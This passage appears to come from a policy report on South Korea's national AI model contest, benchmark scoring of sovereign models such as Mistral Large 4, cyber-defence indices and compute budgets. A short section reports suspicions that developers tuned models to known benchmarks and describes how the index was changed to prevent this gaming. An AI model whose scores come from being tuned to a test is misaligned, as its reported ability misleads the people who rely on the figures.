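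Upstage's own comparison was also more modest than its headline. The company said the preview's 44.4 points put it level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then ten months old. Kim presented the result as a sign that sovereign AI was catching up with the frontier, and set the goal of making the best open-source model by the end of the year.

### How the highest-scoring team was eliminated

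Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the government's scoring. The ministry appears to have multiplied each index score by 25/100, giving Motif 11.75 points and LG 7.75. Under this method, full marks would require an index score of 100, although the best model in the world had 63. If the ministry had measured the teams against its own goal, with full marks for matching the leader, Motif's lead would have been 6.3 points.

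The other 15 benchmark points came from tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body. By the same calculation, the four teams averaged 9.4 out of 25 on the index. Their average across all benchmarks was 22.5 out of 40, so they averaged 13.1 out of 15 on the NIA tests. The teams therefore earned about 87 percent of the available points on the domestic tests and about 38 percent on the international one.

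Motif's lead over Upstage on the index was worth only 2.5 points, while usability and the user evaluation together were worth up to 40. Usability made up 15 of the experts' 35 points, up from 10 in the first round, and the user evaluation added 25. The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user evaluation and 2.4 apart in the expert assessment, so a team that came last in both could lose much more than Motif had gained on the index.

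Money Today called the user evaluation the deciding factor in the outcome. But Ryu said that no single category was decisive and that a different team had come first in each, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The user evaluation had two parts, one by 49 people who use AI professionally and one by 185 members of the public. Ryu said that the public's votes, worth 10 points, had not affected who was eliminated. The ministry withheld the detailed scores, so outsiders cannot check these accounts.

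Motif filed an objection on 27 August. It said it did not expect to reverse the result, but wanted the ministry to explain why the experts disagreed so much with the index and to say whether users had known which company's model they were trying. The second question was reasonable, because Motif is a little-known startup and Koreans are familiar with LG and SK Telecom. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the companies in advance and had withheld the scores to avoid harming them. It promised a final decision within 15 days. A month later, the same three teams were still in the competition.

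The ministry has a better case than the index scores suggest. The index is mainly in English, while the models have to serve Korean offices and public services. Lee reports that SK Telecom did very well in Korean and mathematics and already had large commercial deployments, and that Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum and to Korean-made chips. A government that wants its companies to use domestic AI has good reason to reward these strengths. But the choice left the project further from its 95 percent target, since the best remaining score ratio dropped from 75 to 59 percent once Motif was out.

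### Suspicions of tuning

During the evaluation, a dispute arose over "benchmaxxing", the tuning of models to known tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The firm said it had found no proof of systematic memorisation or overfitting (learning the test material so closely that the skill does not carry over to new tasks), and the ministry did not factor the matter into the scores.

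The August investigation found no proof of wrongdoing by the teams, which was enough for the ministry to run a fair contest. The finding is weaker evidence that their models would score as well on unfamiliar work, because a model can be tuned to a benchmark without memorising the answers. In August, only about a fifth of the index's weight came from held-out tests. Artificial Analysis doubled that share in September, expressly to prevent gaming, so Motif's score on a later version would be better evidence of how its model handles unfamiliar work than the investigation is.

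### Agentic and cyber capability

A ministry official said that Motif had come close to the world's leading companies on difficult agentic and coding benchmarks (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*). If true, this would be the most important result of the round, because Chinese developers with far more resources still trailed on such work. The official gave no figures, but the index weights allow a rough check.

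Three agentic tests made up half of the index in August: office work (20 percent), command-line tasks (16 percent) and the banking test (14 percent). Motif 3 trailed Opus 5 by 16 points overall. If it had equalled Opus 5 on all three agentic tests, it would have trailed by an average of 32 points on the other half of the index, which mostly covered knowledge, science and long documents. If it had trailed by an average of 10 points on the agentic tests, the average gap on the other half would have been 22 points.

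Gaps as wide as 32 points are hard to reconcile with the other half of the index, which included GPQA Diamond, a science test on which even the followers do well. The deficits on the remaining tests would have to be wider still. Motif 3 was therefore probably well short of Opus 5 on the agentic tests taken together. It may have come close on one of them, or close to a weaker leader, and either would be consistent with the official's remark.

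There is no remark about cyber capability to check. None of the ministry's three categories covered it, and the index had no test devoted to finding, exploiting or repairing software weaknesses, though some command-line tasks call on related skills. Any other cyber test would have been among the NIA's 15 points, so cyber capability could have had little or no influence on the result. A team could have won the round with a model that was no use against hackers. The 95 percent target, as the ministry measured it, therefore does not show how close South Korea is to the frontier in cyber capability.

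Version 5.0.1 of the index has no dedicated cyber test either. If the third round relies on the same index, the ministry will have to add one of its own.

### From one programme to two

When the ministry announced the August results, Ryu said there was general agreement that the government should change its approach if it wanted models comparable to the frontier. The ministry was already considering whether to concentrate its money on one large model. Nine days later Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, asked whether an evaluation system from a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI changed every three to six months.

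By late September there were reports that the ministry might cancel the final round, which Bae denied. The government decided to continue the existing project, but with a focus on industrial and public use, and to run the 4.7 trillion won frontier programme alongside it. Bae told parliament in October that the existing project should bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use around the world, as Lee reports. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, explains that the state will invest the 4.7 trillion won as equity, so that the public can share in any returns, and that companies must match it with private money.

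Bae said the new programme was meant to solve problems "facing humanity" that had been out of reach and to respond to cybersecurity threats. Ryu traced the change to April, when the preview of Claude Mythos convinced officials and companies that the competition had entered a new phase. When the ministry asked the competing teams, they said catching up would take a pooled effort, not just more chips for each team.

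The frontier programme aims to come close to China's best open models, not the leading American ones. Ryu dismissed "95 percent of the frontier" as a vague standard and said the ministry was working out concrete goals with experts.

On the index, the new goal is hardly lower than the old one. In October, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 95 percent of the leader's score, so a Korean model that equalled it would have just about met the target that Ryu called vague. The goals would differ more on tests where China's models trail further, such as the cyber ranges. The Chinese models will also have improved by the time a programme that begins in March 2027 produces anything.

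It is also odd that both tracks are now measured against open-weight models. The older project is supposed to approach the widely used ones and the new project the best ones, and many of these come from the same few Chinese companies. The difference may be clear inside the ministry, but outsiders will need separate numbers for each track to judge whether either has succeeded.

The most obvious omission is a cyber goal. The government cites cyber threats as a reason to spend 4.7 trillion won, yet it has no published baseline cyber score for any of its national models. Its budget proposal also includes money for specialised security models and for systems that detect and repel AI-driven attacks, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Those may counter the threat more cheaply than a general model, and the government could find out by running the same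 cyber test on both.

### The dispute over the change

Bae defends the two tracks by arguing that different users need different things. "Not all AI needed in industries has to be a massive frontier model," he wrote in September. A factory may care more about cost, speed and security. He also argued that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could grow far wider.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the division will last. Once a Korean frontier model exists, he expects companies and public bodies to use it instead of the older project's models, leaving that project little purpose except to fulfil a policy. He would rather concentrate the money on the frontier. His argument depends on the new programme succeeding. If it fails or takes several years, the older project's models may be the only domestic options, and even a successful frontier model may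 cost too much for routine work. But he has identified a real weakness, since the ministry has asked companies to keep competing for a prize whose value it may soon reduce.

Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University accepts that the government may start a new programme, but he wants it to say first what the programme should achieve and how long that will take. He points out that the older project also aimed to build a frontier model, by the standards of its time. He suggests building on the existing models and warns against paying twice for the same datasets. The ministry has partly addressed his concerns by promising to transfer technology and staff from the old project to the new one, but it has not decided how.

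The harshest criticism came from Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker. The government had said it made the change because American and Chinese models kept advancing. Han replied that they had been advancing in 2025 as well and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

The record largely supports him. The ministry had defined its target relative to models no more than six months old, so it plainly expected the leading models to improve. In January, three months before Mythos appeared, K-EXAONE had only 63 percent of the leader's score. The April jump widened a gap that was already large. In the government's favour, January was the first of three rounds and LG had not yet used all its data, so a shortfall then did not prove failure. Few outside the American laboratories foresaw how much better Mythos would be at hacking, and the government would deserve more blame for ignoring it than for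 changing course.

Upstage's Kim argued that South Korea should keep going and raise its own AI ability as far as it can, because AI is a strategic asset and any country that supplies it can cut it off, as the US had just done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He called the state's support timely but said it needed to be more than ten times larger. Kim has an interest in the matter, since Upstage receives that support and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But his argument does not depend on South Korea reaching its 95 percent target. A model with 59 percent of the leader's score is worth having if the alternative is no model, although a country that can download a better Chinese model is not in that position.

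Others object to how the government is setting up the new programme. In an October hearing, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put its total size at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion of private money. He feared that it could give a monopoly to a favoured group and pressure companies to contribute. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, reports Bae's answer that the ministry had first meant to give the frontier work to the older project's two finalists, but switched to an open competition and to equity because giving so much to two companies would look like favouritism.

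The open competition overlaps with the older project. The ministry planned to invite bids in December and choose the recipients as early as February, the same month it picks the older project's two finalists. Those finalists may apply for the frontier programme but have no automatic place in it. One of the older project's expert judges told 이 that companies were bound to find this confusing. The schedule is also tight, because the state-owned Korea Development Bank must review the investment, which Ryu expects to take considerable time, as 안 reports.

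*‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung confirmed the 4.7 trillion won in November. The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December. *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026) lists 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and staff to begin work on a top-level Korean model, which appears to be the same money rounded slightly differently. Ryu had said the ministry would invite bids as soon as the Assembly approved the budget, but 박's report of the vote mentions no invitation.

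Much of the reaction to the vote concerned customers rather than scores. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, urged the government to become the first buyer of Korean AI services, because young companies struggle to win orders without past sales. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, reports that Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, wanted the government to judge its spending by how many companies grow through AI and how much economic value they create. By that standard, the older project could succeed with models far below 95 percent of the frontier if Korean companies found them good enough to pay for.

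## Test results of other national models

In October 2026 France overtook South Korea as the country with the best-scoring model from outside the US and China. Mistral AI offered the model, Mistral Large 4, as a preview on 6 October and released it as open weights on 29 October. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that it beat every other model from outside the US and China but scored below Chinese open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

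Mistral trained the model from scratch in its own European data centres in about two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Its scores therefore reflect what a European developer can do without building on foreign weights. Mistral said the preview was already competitive with the world's best open models and far ahead of any from the US or Europe. It made no such general claim about the closed American models, and *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (LeMagIT, 2026) judged that Large 4 could not rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

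### Scores on the common index

The table gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with South Korea's best model for comparison. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

| Model | Index version | Score | Leader's score | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 (South Korea) | 4.1.1 | 47 | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 75% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 4.3 | 38 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra) | 72% |
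| Mistral Large 4, preview | 4.3 | 38 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 66% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 5 | 25 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 43% |
| Mistral Large 4, released weights | 5 | 26 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 45% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 5 | 4 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 7% |

Large 4 would have needed 55 points, more than twice its score, to reach 95 percent of the leader's score. Newer American models have come out since, so the ratio of its score to the leader's in December is probably even lower.

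The fall from 66 to 43 percent happened without any change in either model. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, with 60 percent of the score coming from tests with private questions or answers. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated news summary, twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from 95 to 79 percent of the leader's score, so a Korean model that equalled it would no longer come close to the old national target.

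One possible reason is that developers of open models had tuned them to the older public tests. But the new tests are also harder for these models, which would lower their scores even without such tuning. Terminal-Bench-Science, in which an agent carries out scientific research tasks, now makes up 15 percent of the index, and most of the open-weight models tested scored under 10 percent on it. A model that scored 50 percent on whatever this test replaced and 10 percent on this one would lose six points from that change alone.

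The version 5 results also weaken Mistral's claim to be far ahead of other Western open models. The preview tied at 25 points with Muse Spark Open, from the American company Meta.

The ratio also depends on how much computing the leading model uses. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting, which cost $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, which cost $0.98. Large 4 reached 74 percent of the lower score. That comparison may be more relevant for a government that would never pay for the highest setting, although GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for only $1.27 per task.

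### How many months behind

The Artificial Analysis index gives only a rough idea of Large 4's lag. On version 4.3, Large 4's preview scored 38, while Claude Fable 5, which had come out about four months earlier, scored 50, so the lag was more than four months. It was probably more than five months, because GPT-5.5, released in April, was only five points behind Fable 5 on the June version. GPT-5.5 would also have outscored Large 4 on version 4.3 unless the newer tests more than doubled that gap.

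The upper limit on how far Large 4 trails the leading US models is less certain. DeepSeek V4 Pro's August update scored 36 on version 4.3, slightly below Large 4. CAISI had found the original V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, from August 2025. If Large 4 is at least as good as the original V4 Pro, it was at most 14 months behind in October. But CAISI used different tests, on which Large 4 might do better or worse.

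A range of five to 14 months is too wide to show whether Mistral is catching up, because Mistral Medium 3's gap of about eight months in May 2025 falls well within that range.

### Knowledge questions and agentic work

Raschka (2026) lists Large 4's scores in the four equally weighted categories that make up version 5. Artificial Analysis' announcement doesn't list category scores for Opus 5.5, but it gives enough individual results to calculate one and put limits on the others.

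Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 60 percent of the science category, and research-level physics problems make up the other 40 percent. Opus 5.5 scored 59 and 61 on these, so its science score is about 60. Its highest possible scores in knowledge work and coding come from combining the best result any model achieved on each test. Since its four category scores must average 58, the science score and these two maximums give the lowest score it could have in the general category.

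| Category | Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (office tasks and documents) | 41 | at most 62 | at least 66% |
| General (exam questions and factual knowledge) | 32 | 54 to 87 | 36% to 59% |
| Coding | 19 | 28 to 54 | 35% to 68% |
| Science (research agents and physics problems) | 13 | 60 | 22% |

The US and Chinese results suggested that followers come closest to the leaders on questions and fall furthest behind in difficult agentic work. Large 4 fits this pattern in science, where its ratio is well below its ratio in the general category, whatever Opus 5.5's exact general score is. The leader did about as well on the science tests as on the whole index, while Large 4 scored only half its own average. Even if Large 4 had solved none of the physics problems, it could have scored at most 22 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63 percent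 for GPT-6 Astra.

The coding result is inconclusive because its possible range overlaps with that of the general category. Large 4's highest ratio is in knowledge work, which includes agentic tasks. This seems to contradict the pattern, but it is poor evidence that the model is close to the frontier in office tasks, because 60 percent of the category comes from AA-Briefcase, a test scored on an Elo scale. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and like CAISI's ability scale it has no natural zero. The index subtracts 500 from each rating and divides the result by 2,000. Subtracting a larger number would lower a follower's ratio.

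These figures show little sign of the near-parity that Chinese models reached in mathematics, but Artificial Analysis has been removing nearly saturated tests, such as those in mathematics, from its index.

### Mistral's coding figures

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It reports 19.7 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. It also reports 48 percent on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, about the same as China's GLM-5.3, while using 47 percent fewer tokens.

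These figures look better than the ones behind the main index. Under the index's weights, 19.7 and 41 percent would give a coding score of 28, but Large 4 has a 19. The most likely explanation is a difference in harness, the agent software that runs the model during a test. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode in its own harness, while Mistral took its figures from FrontierCode's developer, Cognition, and from the separate Coding Agent Index. Large 4 may do much better in some harnesses than in others, but the American models might gain as much, and Mistral's charts for these three tests include no closed American model.

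The ranking of the open models may also depend on the harness. In Mistral's chart, Large 4 beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode by 19.7 to 19.3. In Artificial Analysis' run, an October version of the DeepSeek model scored 28 percent. Large 4's coding score in that run is the average of its FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench results, so it could have matched DeepSeek on FrontierCode only if it had scored about 5 percent or less on Terminal-Bench. Mistral's comparison also left out Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public. Kimi had the highest Terminal-Bench score in Artificial Analysis' run, at 67 percent.

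Mistral reports one comparison with a leading American model. The data company Surge AI had people judge pairs of coding answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Large 4's answer to Opus 5.5's on 22 percent of prompts, and to Kimi K3's on 64 percent. This is consistent with the independent tests, in which Large 4 was also well behind the American leader. However, Mistral commissioned the comparison, and people's preference for an answer is a weaker measure than whether the code works.

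In the three weeks between Large 4's preview and its release, extra reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28 to 41 percent. Terminal-Bench has a 10 percent weight in the main index, so this gain alone adds 1.3 points. The model's total rose by one point, so the extra training hardly affected the overall gap. It also made the model faster, cutting the average time per index task from 25 minutes to 15, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*.

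### Cyber defence

Large 4 has an independent cyber score, which makes it unusual among the sovereign models discussed so far. It scored 51 percent on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) built this index from three tests of defensive work:

- CWE-Bench-AA has 120 unpublished tasks in which a model must find and repair a flaw in real software without breaking anything else.
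- DeepsecBench-AA checks whether a model can find flaws that human experts have confirmed.
- CyberGym-E2E-AA asks a model to find a memory error in each of 131 open-source projects, reproduce it and repair it.

Two Chinese open-weight models scored higher than Large 4 in Mistral's chart, with 57 and 56 percent. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Large 4 was nonetheless among the top five models of any kind. It scored 82 percent on the test of reproducing a flaw, which Mistral called the highest result of any model.

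But Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on the reproduction test because they refused the task, which could distort the overall result. If the three tests count equally, Large 4's scores of 82 on that test and 51 overall mean it averaged about 36 on the other two. An American model that refused the whole reproduction test would need to average about 77 on the other two to tie with it. So a model could score twice as high as Large 4 at finding flaws and still not rank above it.

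The ranking is still useful to defenders who can buy only the public American models. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that independent tests support Mistral's claims about cyber defence but expose weaknesses in programming. It also says the French security firm Orange Cyberdefense intends to test the model in depth. But the index does not show that Large 4 is as skilled as the American models. Showing that would require comparing the models with their guardrails off, or on tasks that none of them refuses.

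Mistral's announcement also quotes the consultancy Booz Allen as finding that, in searches of source code, the model matched "other frontier cyber models" in recall, which is the share of real vulnerabilities a model finds. Recall does not count false alarms, so a model could score very well by flagging almost every line, which would not help a security team.

These results do not measure offensive ability, since Artificial Analysis does not ask models to build a working exploit. Without a test like AISI's ranges, nobody can say how far Large 4 trails the US models in attacking a network. Large 4's defensive score is a poor guide to its offensive ability, because GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, scored only 36 percent on the defensive index, well below Large 4.

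Refusals would complicate such a test. Mistral says the released model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, and the company offers a less restricted version only to vetted partners.

### Canada, the UAE, India, Japan and Switzerland

If Large 4 was the best model from outside the US and China on 9 October, no other model from outside those countries that Artificial Analysis had tested by then could have scored above 38 on version 4.3 of its index. This limit applies to any tested models from Canada's Cohere, the UAE's Falcon and K2 models, India's Sarvam and BharatGen, Japan's state-backed models and Switzerland's Apertus. A score of 38 was 72 percent of the top score in September. A target of 95 percent would have required just over 50 points, so none of the tested models met it on this index.

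The ceiling rules out overall parity, but it does not show how far below Large 4 each model scored or how the models ranked. It also does not limit their results on any single test. Large 4's category scores range from 13 to 41, so a model with a lower total could still beat it in coding or science. A model's agentic or cyber gap could therefore be larger or smaller than Large 4's.

### Models built for other purposes

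A near-parity target makes sense for a model like Large 4, whose developer wants to compete with the best open models, but much less sense for Mistral Small 4, which was released in March 2026 and is meant to be cheap and quick. Small 4's score is 7 percent of the leader's, and it takes an average of 1.7 minutes per index task.

The index is also so hard that it can't distinguish between models of this kind. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 5 and Small 4 scored 4, and a one-point difference is almost no help in predicting which would be better at sorting letters or answering routine questions.

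Apertus was built to be open and multilingual. A score ratio doesn't measure openness, which Artificial Analysis covers in a separate index. The main index also gives little weight to multilingual ability. Raschka notes that version 5 consists mainly of English text tasks, so it would largely miss an advantage in Hindi, Arabic or Romansh. It also misses much of Mistral's work to train Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. South Korea's teams also did much better on domestic tests than on the international index.

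These models need targets that match their purpose, such as accuracy in the national language or the cost of completing a public service task. As an example of a job that does not need a frontier model, Barczentewicz describes his system for legal and policy research, which uses Chinese models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, a small fraction of Large 4's trillion. He still relies on frontier models to write the code and check the results, and he warns that getting good work out of a smaller model can take enough time and expertise to cancel out the saving.

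## Compute, money and the pace of the frontier

We can count the arithmetic used to train a model, and so ask whether a country can afford as much as the leading laboratories use. Epoch AI estimates how many operations (single additions or multiplications) went into training some well-known models, and labels each estimate with its confidence level. The last column gives each model's score on Epoch AI's general capability index.

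| Model | Release | Training operations | Confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (China) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
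| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |

The two largest figures are the least certain because American laboratories rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, so training compute can only be compared with the frontier of summer 2025. Today's leading models may have used much more.

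### What 1,000 chips can train

South Korea's science ministry is giving each of the three remaining teams in its national competition about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다* (한, 2026). The number of operations this allows is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed a real training run achieves, and the number of seconds.

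NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists 36 × 10^15 operations a second for a board of eight chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard training format. That is 4.5 × 10^15 per chip, but the figure has an asterisk, most likely because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers set to zero. Training can rarely use this shortcut, so the realistic maximum is half as much, 2.25 × 10^15 per chip. A datasheet for a similar eight-chip system from NVIDIA (2024) supports the halving, since it lists two speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, one exactly half the other.

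Chips also spend much of a training run waiting for data from one another. If they achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed, which is a reasonable assumption for a well-run project, the sum is:

1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^25

This is about 2.4 times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, a fifth of its estimate for GPT-5 and a thirty-fifth of its estimate for Grok 4. A team that spent only half of the six months on its final run would still exceed the Kimi K2.5 estimate. A team that could do most of its training in 8-bit arithmetic might perform almost twice as much computation.

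The ministry puts the rent for each team's chips at about 40 billion won, or $30 million. At the same rate, a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost about $12 million, one the size of GPT-5's about $140 million and one the size of Grok 4's about $1 billion. A rich country could pay for any of these, and the first two would cost less than many public building projects.

South Korea may already have had enough chips for a run of GPT-5's size. According to 한, the state can use 8,160 B200s from its 2025 purchases, and a single operator, NHN Cloud, has 6,120 of them. Those 6,120 chips could perform about 8.7 × 10^25 operations in six months. The ministry instead divided 3,000 chips among three teams, as a competition requires. Concentrating the chips on one run would also have left fewer for the universities and companies that had been using the same stock. 김 reports that the computer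 scientist Ko Byoung-chul wants the government to set aside some of its chips for small firms and university laboratories, and to supply them when researchers need them, at an affordable price.

### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 1.4 × 10^25 applies only if a team knows in advance exactly which model to train. In practice, developers first run many smaller experiments to choose the model's design and data mixture, and some large runs fail. In the Thomson Reuters project described earlier, computing for the final run was about 1 percent of the total cost. That project started from a finished Chinese model, so the proportion would differ for a model trained from scratch, but in either case the cost of the final run is a poor guide to the cost of the whole programme.

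Reinforcement learning can also take a great deal of computing, especially for agents. Processing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses. If a model uses 32 billion parameters per token and makes 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, as a hard mathematics problem might need, the total is 6.4 × 10^20 operations, a tiny addition to the training run. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the limit AISI sets for its simulated network attacks, the total rises to 6.4 × 10^24, more than the estimated computing for Kimi K2.5's whole training run.

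The second case is extreme, because developers can train on shorter tasks and an agent that rereads its earlier work can reuse much of the computation. But practice on long tasks clearly takes far more computation per attempt, which is one possible explanation for why followers come closest to the leaders in mathematics and fall furthest behind in long tasks.

Running the finished model also takes compute. According to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, the South Korean government expects to rent about 2,000 B200s for a public chatbot and agent service, which an official estimates would be enough for ten million users a day. That is twice as many B200s as each team has for training. An agent that works for hours on each task would need far more compute per user than a chatbot does.

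### South Korea's 10,000 newer chips

The frontier project that South Korea plans to begin in March 2027 is much larger. In September, officials said they wanted a model on a par with the world's frontier models, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). Of its 4.7 trillion won, about 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, and 0.8 trillion is for data.

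Wccftech lists a speed of 4 × 10^15 operations a second for one Rubin chip in 16-bit arithmetic. With the same assumptions as before, 10,000 of them could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in six months. This is 18 times what each team has now, nearly four times the estimate for GPT-5 and half the estimate for Grok 4. The chip is faster in 8-bit arithmetic, at 17.5 × 10^15 operations a second. If a team could train that way and still achieve 40 percent of the maximum speed, it would reach 1.1 × 10^27 operations in six months, about twice the Grok 4 estimate.

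So the project could pay for a training run as large as those American laboratories carried out in 2025. Even if the chips were ready on the first day, a six-month run would finish in September 2027, more than two years after Grok 4 came out. Nam reports that the two finalists of the older project would each have 1,000 chips throughout 2027. That amounts to about 2.8 × 10^25 operations each over the year.

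Whether the purchase is good value also depends on the arithmetic used. The budget comes to 385 million won per chip. In 2025 the government spent about 1.46 trillion won on a programme that supplied 13,136 chips, or 111 million won each. The new chips would therefore cost about 3.5 times as much. They would be 3.9 times as fast as a B200 in 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.8 times as fast in 16-bit, so a team that cannot train in 8-bit might do better with more of the older chips, although the two budgets may cover different things, such as buildings and electricity.

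Data is a separate constraint. According to 서, the 0.8 trillion won should produce about one trillion tokens of high-quality data. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter used. Even the current allocation of 1,000 chips could therefore train a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token on about 74 trillion tokens. The purchased data would be a small part of such a run, but it could be valuable if it covers work that isn't documented on public web pages, which is probably the data an agent needs most.

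Past spending on data gives some reason for doubt. An expert column by 안 (2026), *AI지원 韓中日 다른 접근..."더 줄까"에서 벗어나야*, describes an August report by South Korea's state auditors on the 1.6 trillion won that the science ministry spent on 908 AI training datasets between 2017 and 2024. Agencies had built similar datasets without coordinating and checked quality in different ways. Some errors went uncorrected because the supplier had gone out of business. Companies still complained that they could not find usable data.

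The same column describes a delay in building a national AI computing centre. Two tenders in 2025 attracted no bidders. Their terms included a 51 percent public stake and a requirement to use Korean-made chips for up to half of the centre by 2030. The government dropped these conditions and found an operator, which it confirmed in May 2026, although the money had been available a year earlier. For a country trying to stay only a few months behind the frontier, losing a year matters more than having a budget that is a quarter too small.

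### The comparison with American capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, adding up the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). South Korea's 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) is about half a percent of that. If private investors add 11 trillion won, as a lawmaker described the plan, the total is still less than 2 percent. President Lee Jae Myung separately announced 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres, which is about $16 billion by Stan's conversion, or about 2 percent of the four companies' planned spending.

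These ratios overstate how hard the task is, because most of the American money does not pay for training. It pays for data centres that serve cloud customers and run finished models for millions of users, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. The equipment also lasts several years. The cost of a complete research programme would be a better comparison for a government that wants one good model, but the companies do not publish it. The estimated $1 billion cost of renting enough chips to repeat Grok 4's training run is a closer comparison than total spending, and South Korea's budget could cover it about three times.

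The capital spending helps indirectly, because a laboratory with access to that much computing can try more designs, train on longer tasks and repeat a failed run without losing half a year. It can also sell access to the resulting model, so customers help pay for the next one.

### The argument from cheap Chinese models

Epoch AI's own data provide the best evidence against treating money as decisive. Kimi K2.5, released about half a year after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with an estimated one eighty-sixth of the training compute. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have used nearly nine times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, also scored higher than it with about an eighth of the compute by the same estimates, so a large training run does not guarantee a lead even among American companies.

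Chinese models have also improved without much larger training runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored four points more than the May 2025 version of R1 with about 5 percent more training compute. GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 each used an estimated 4.4 × 10^24 operations, but GLM-4.7 scored three points higher less than three months later. Better data and methods can therefore account for much of the improvement, though the estimates may miss some of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

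The Korean contest supports the same conclusion. In the second round, the government gave Upstage 512 Nvidia H100 chips and LG 512 of the newer, faster B200s, yet Upstage scored 37 on the Artificial Analysis index and LG scored 31. This is decent evidence that the size of the subsidy did not decide the ranking, but weak evidence about computing power, because the companies may also have used their own machines. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the contest's budget of roughly $350 million "a rounding error compared to US labs" but concludes that building a decent model from scratch may cost less than most people think.

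The first of three replies is that Chinese laboratories can draw on a large pool of researchers who have trained big models, which takes time to build even with money. South Korea offered each team in the first round about $1.4 million to recruit talent from abroad, but Kan and colleagues report that only Upstage accepted.

China has more computing power than all countries other than the United States combined, and a single training run accounts for only a small part of what a Chinese laboratory used to develop its model. A country that matched the 5.8 × 10^24 operations used to train Kimi K2.5, but didn't run the experiments behind it, would probably get a worse model.

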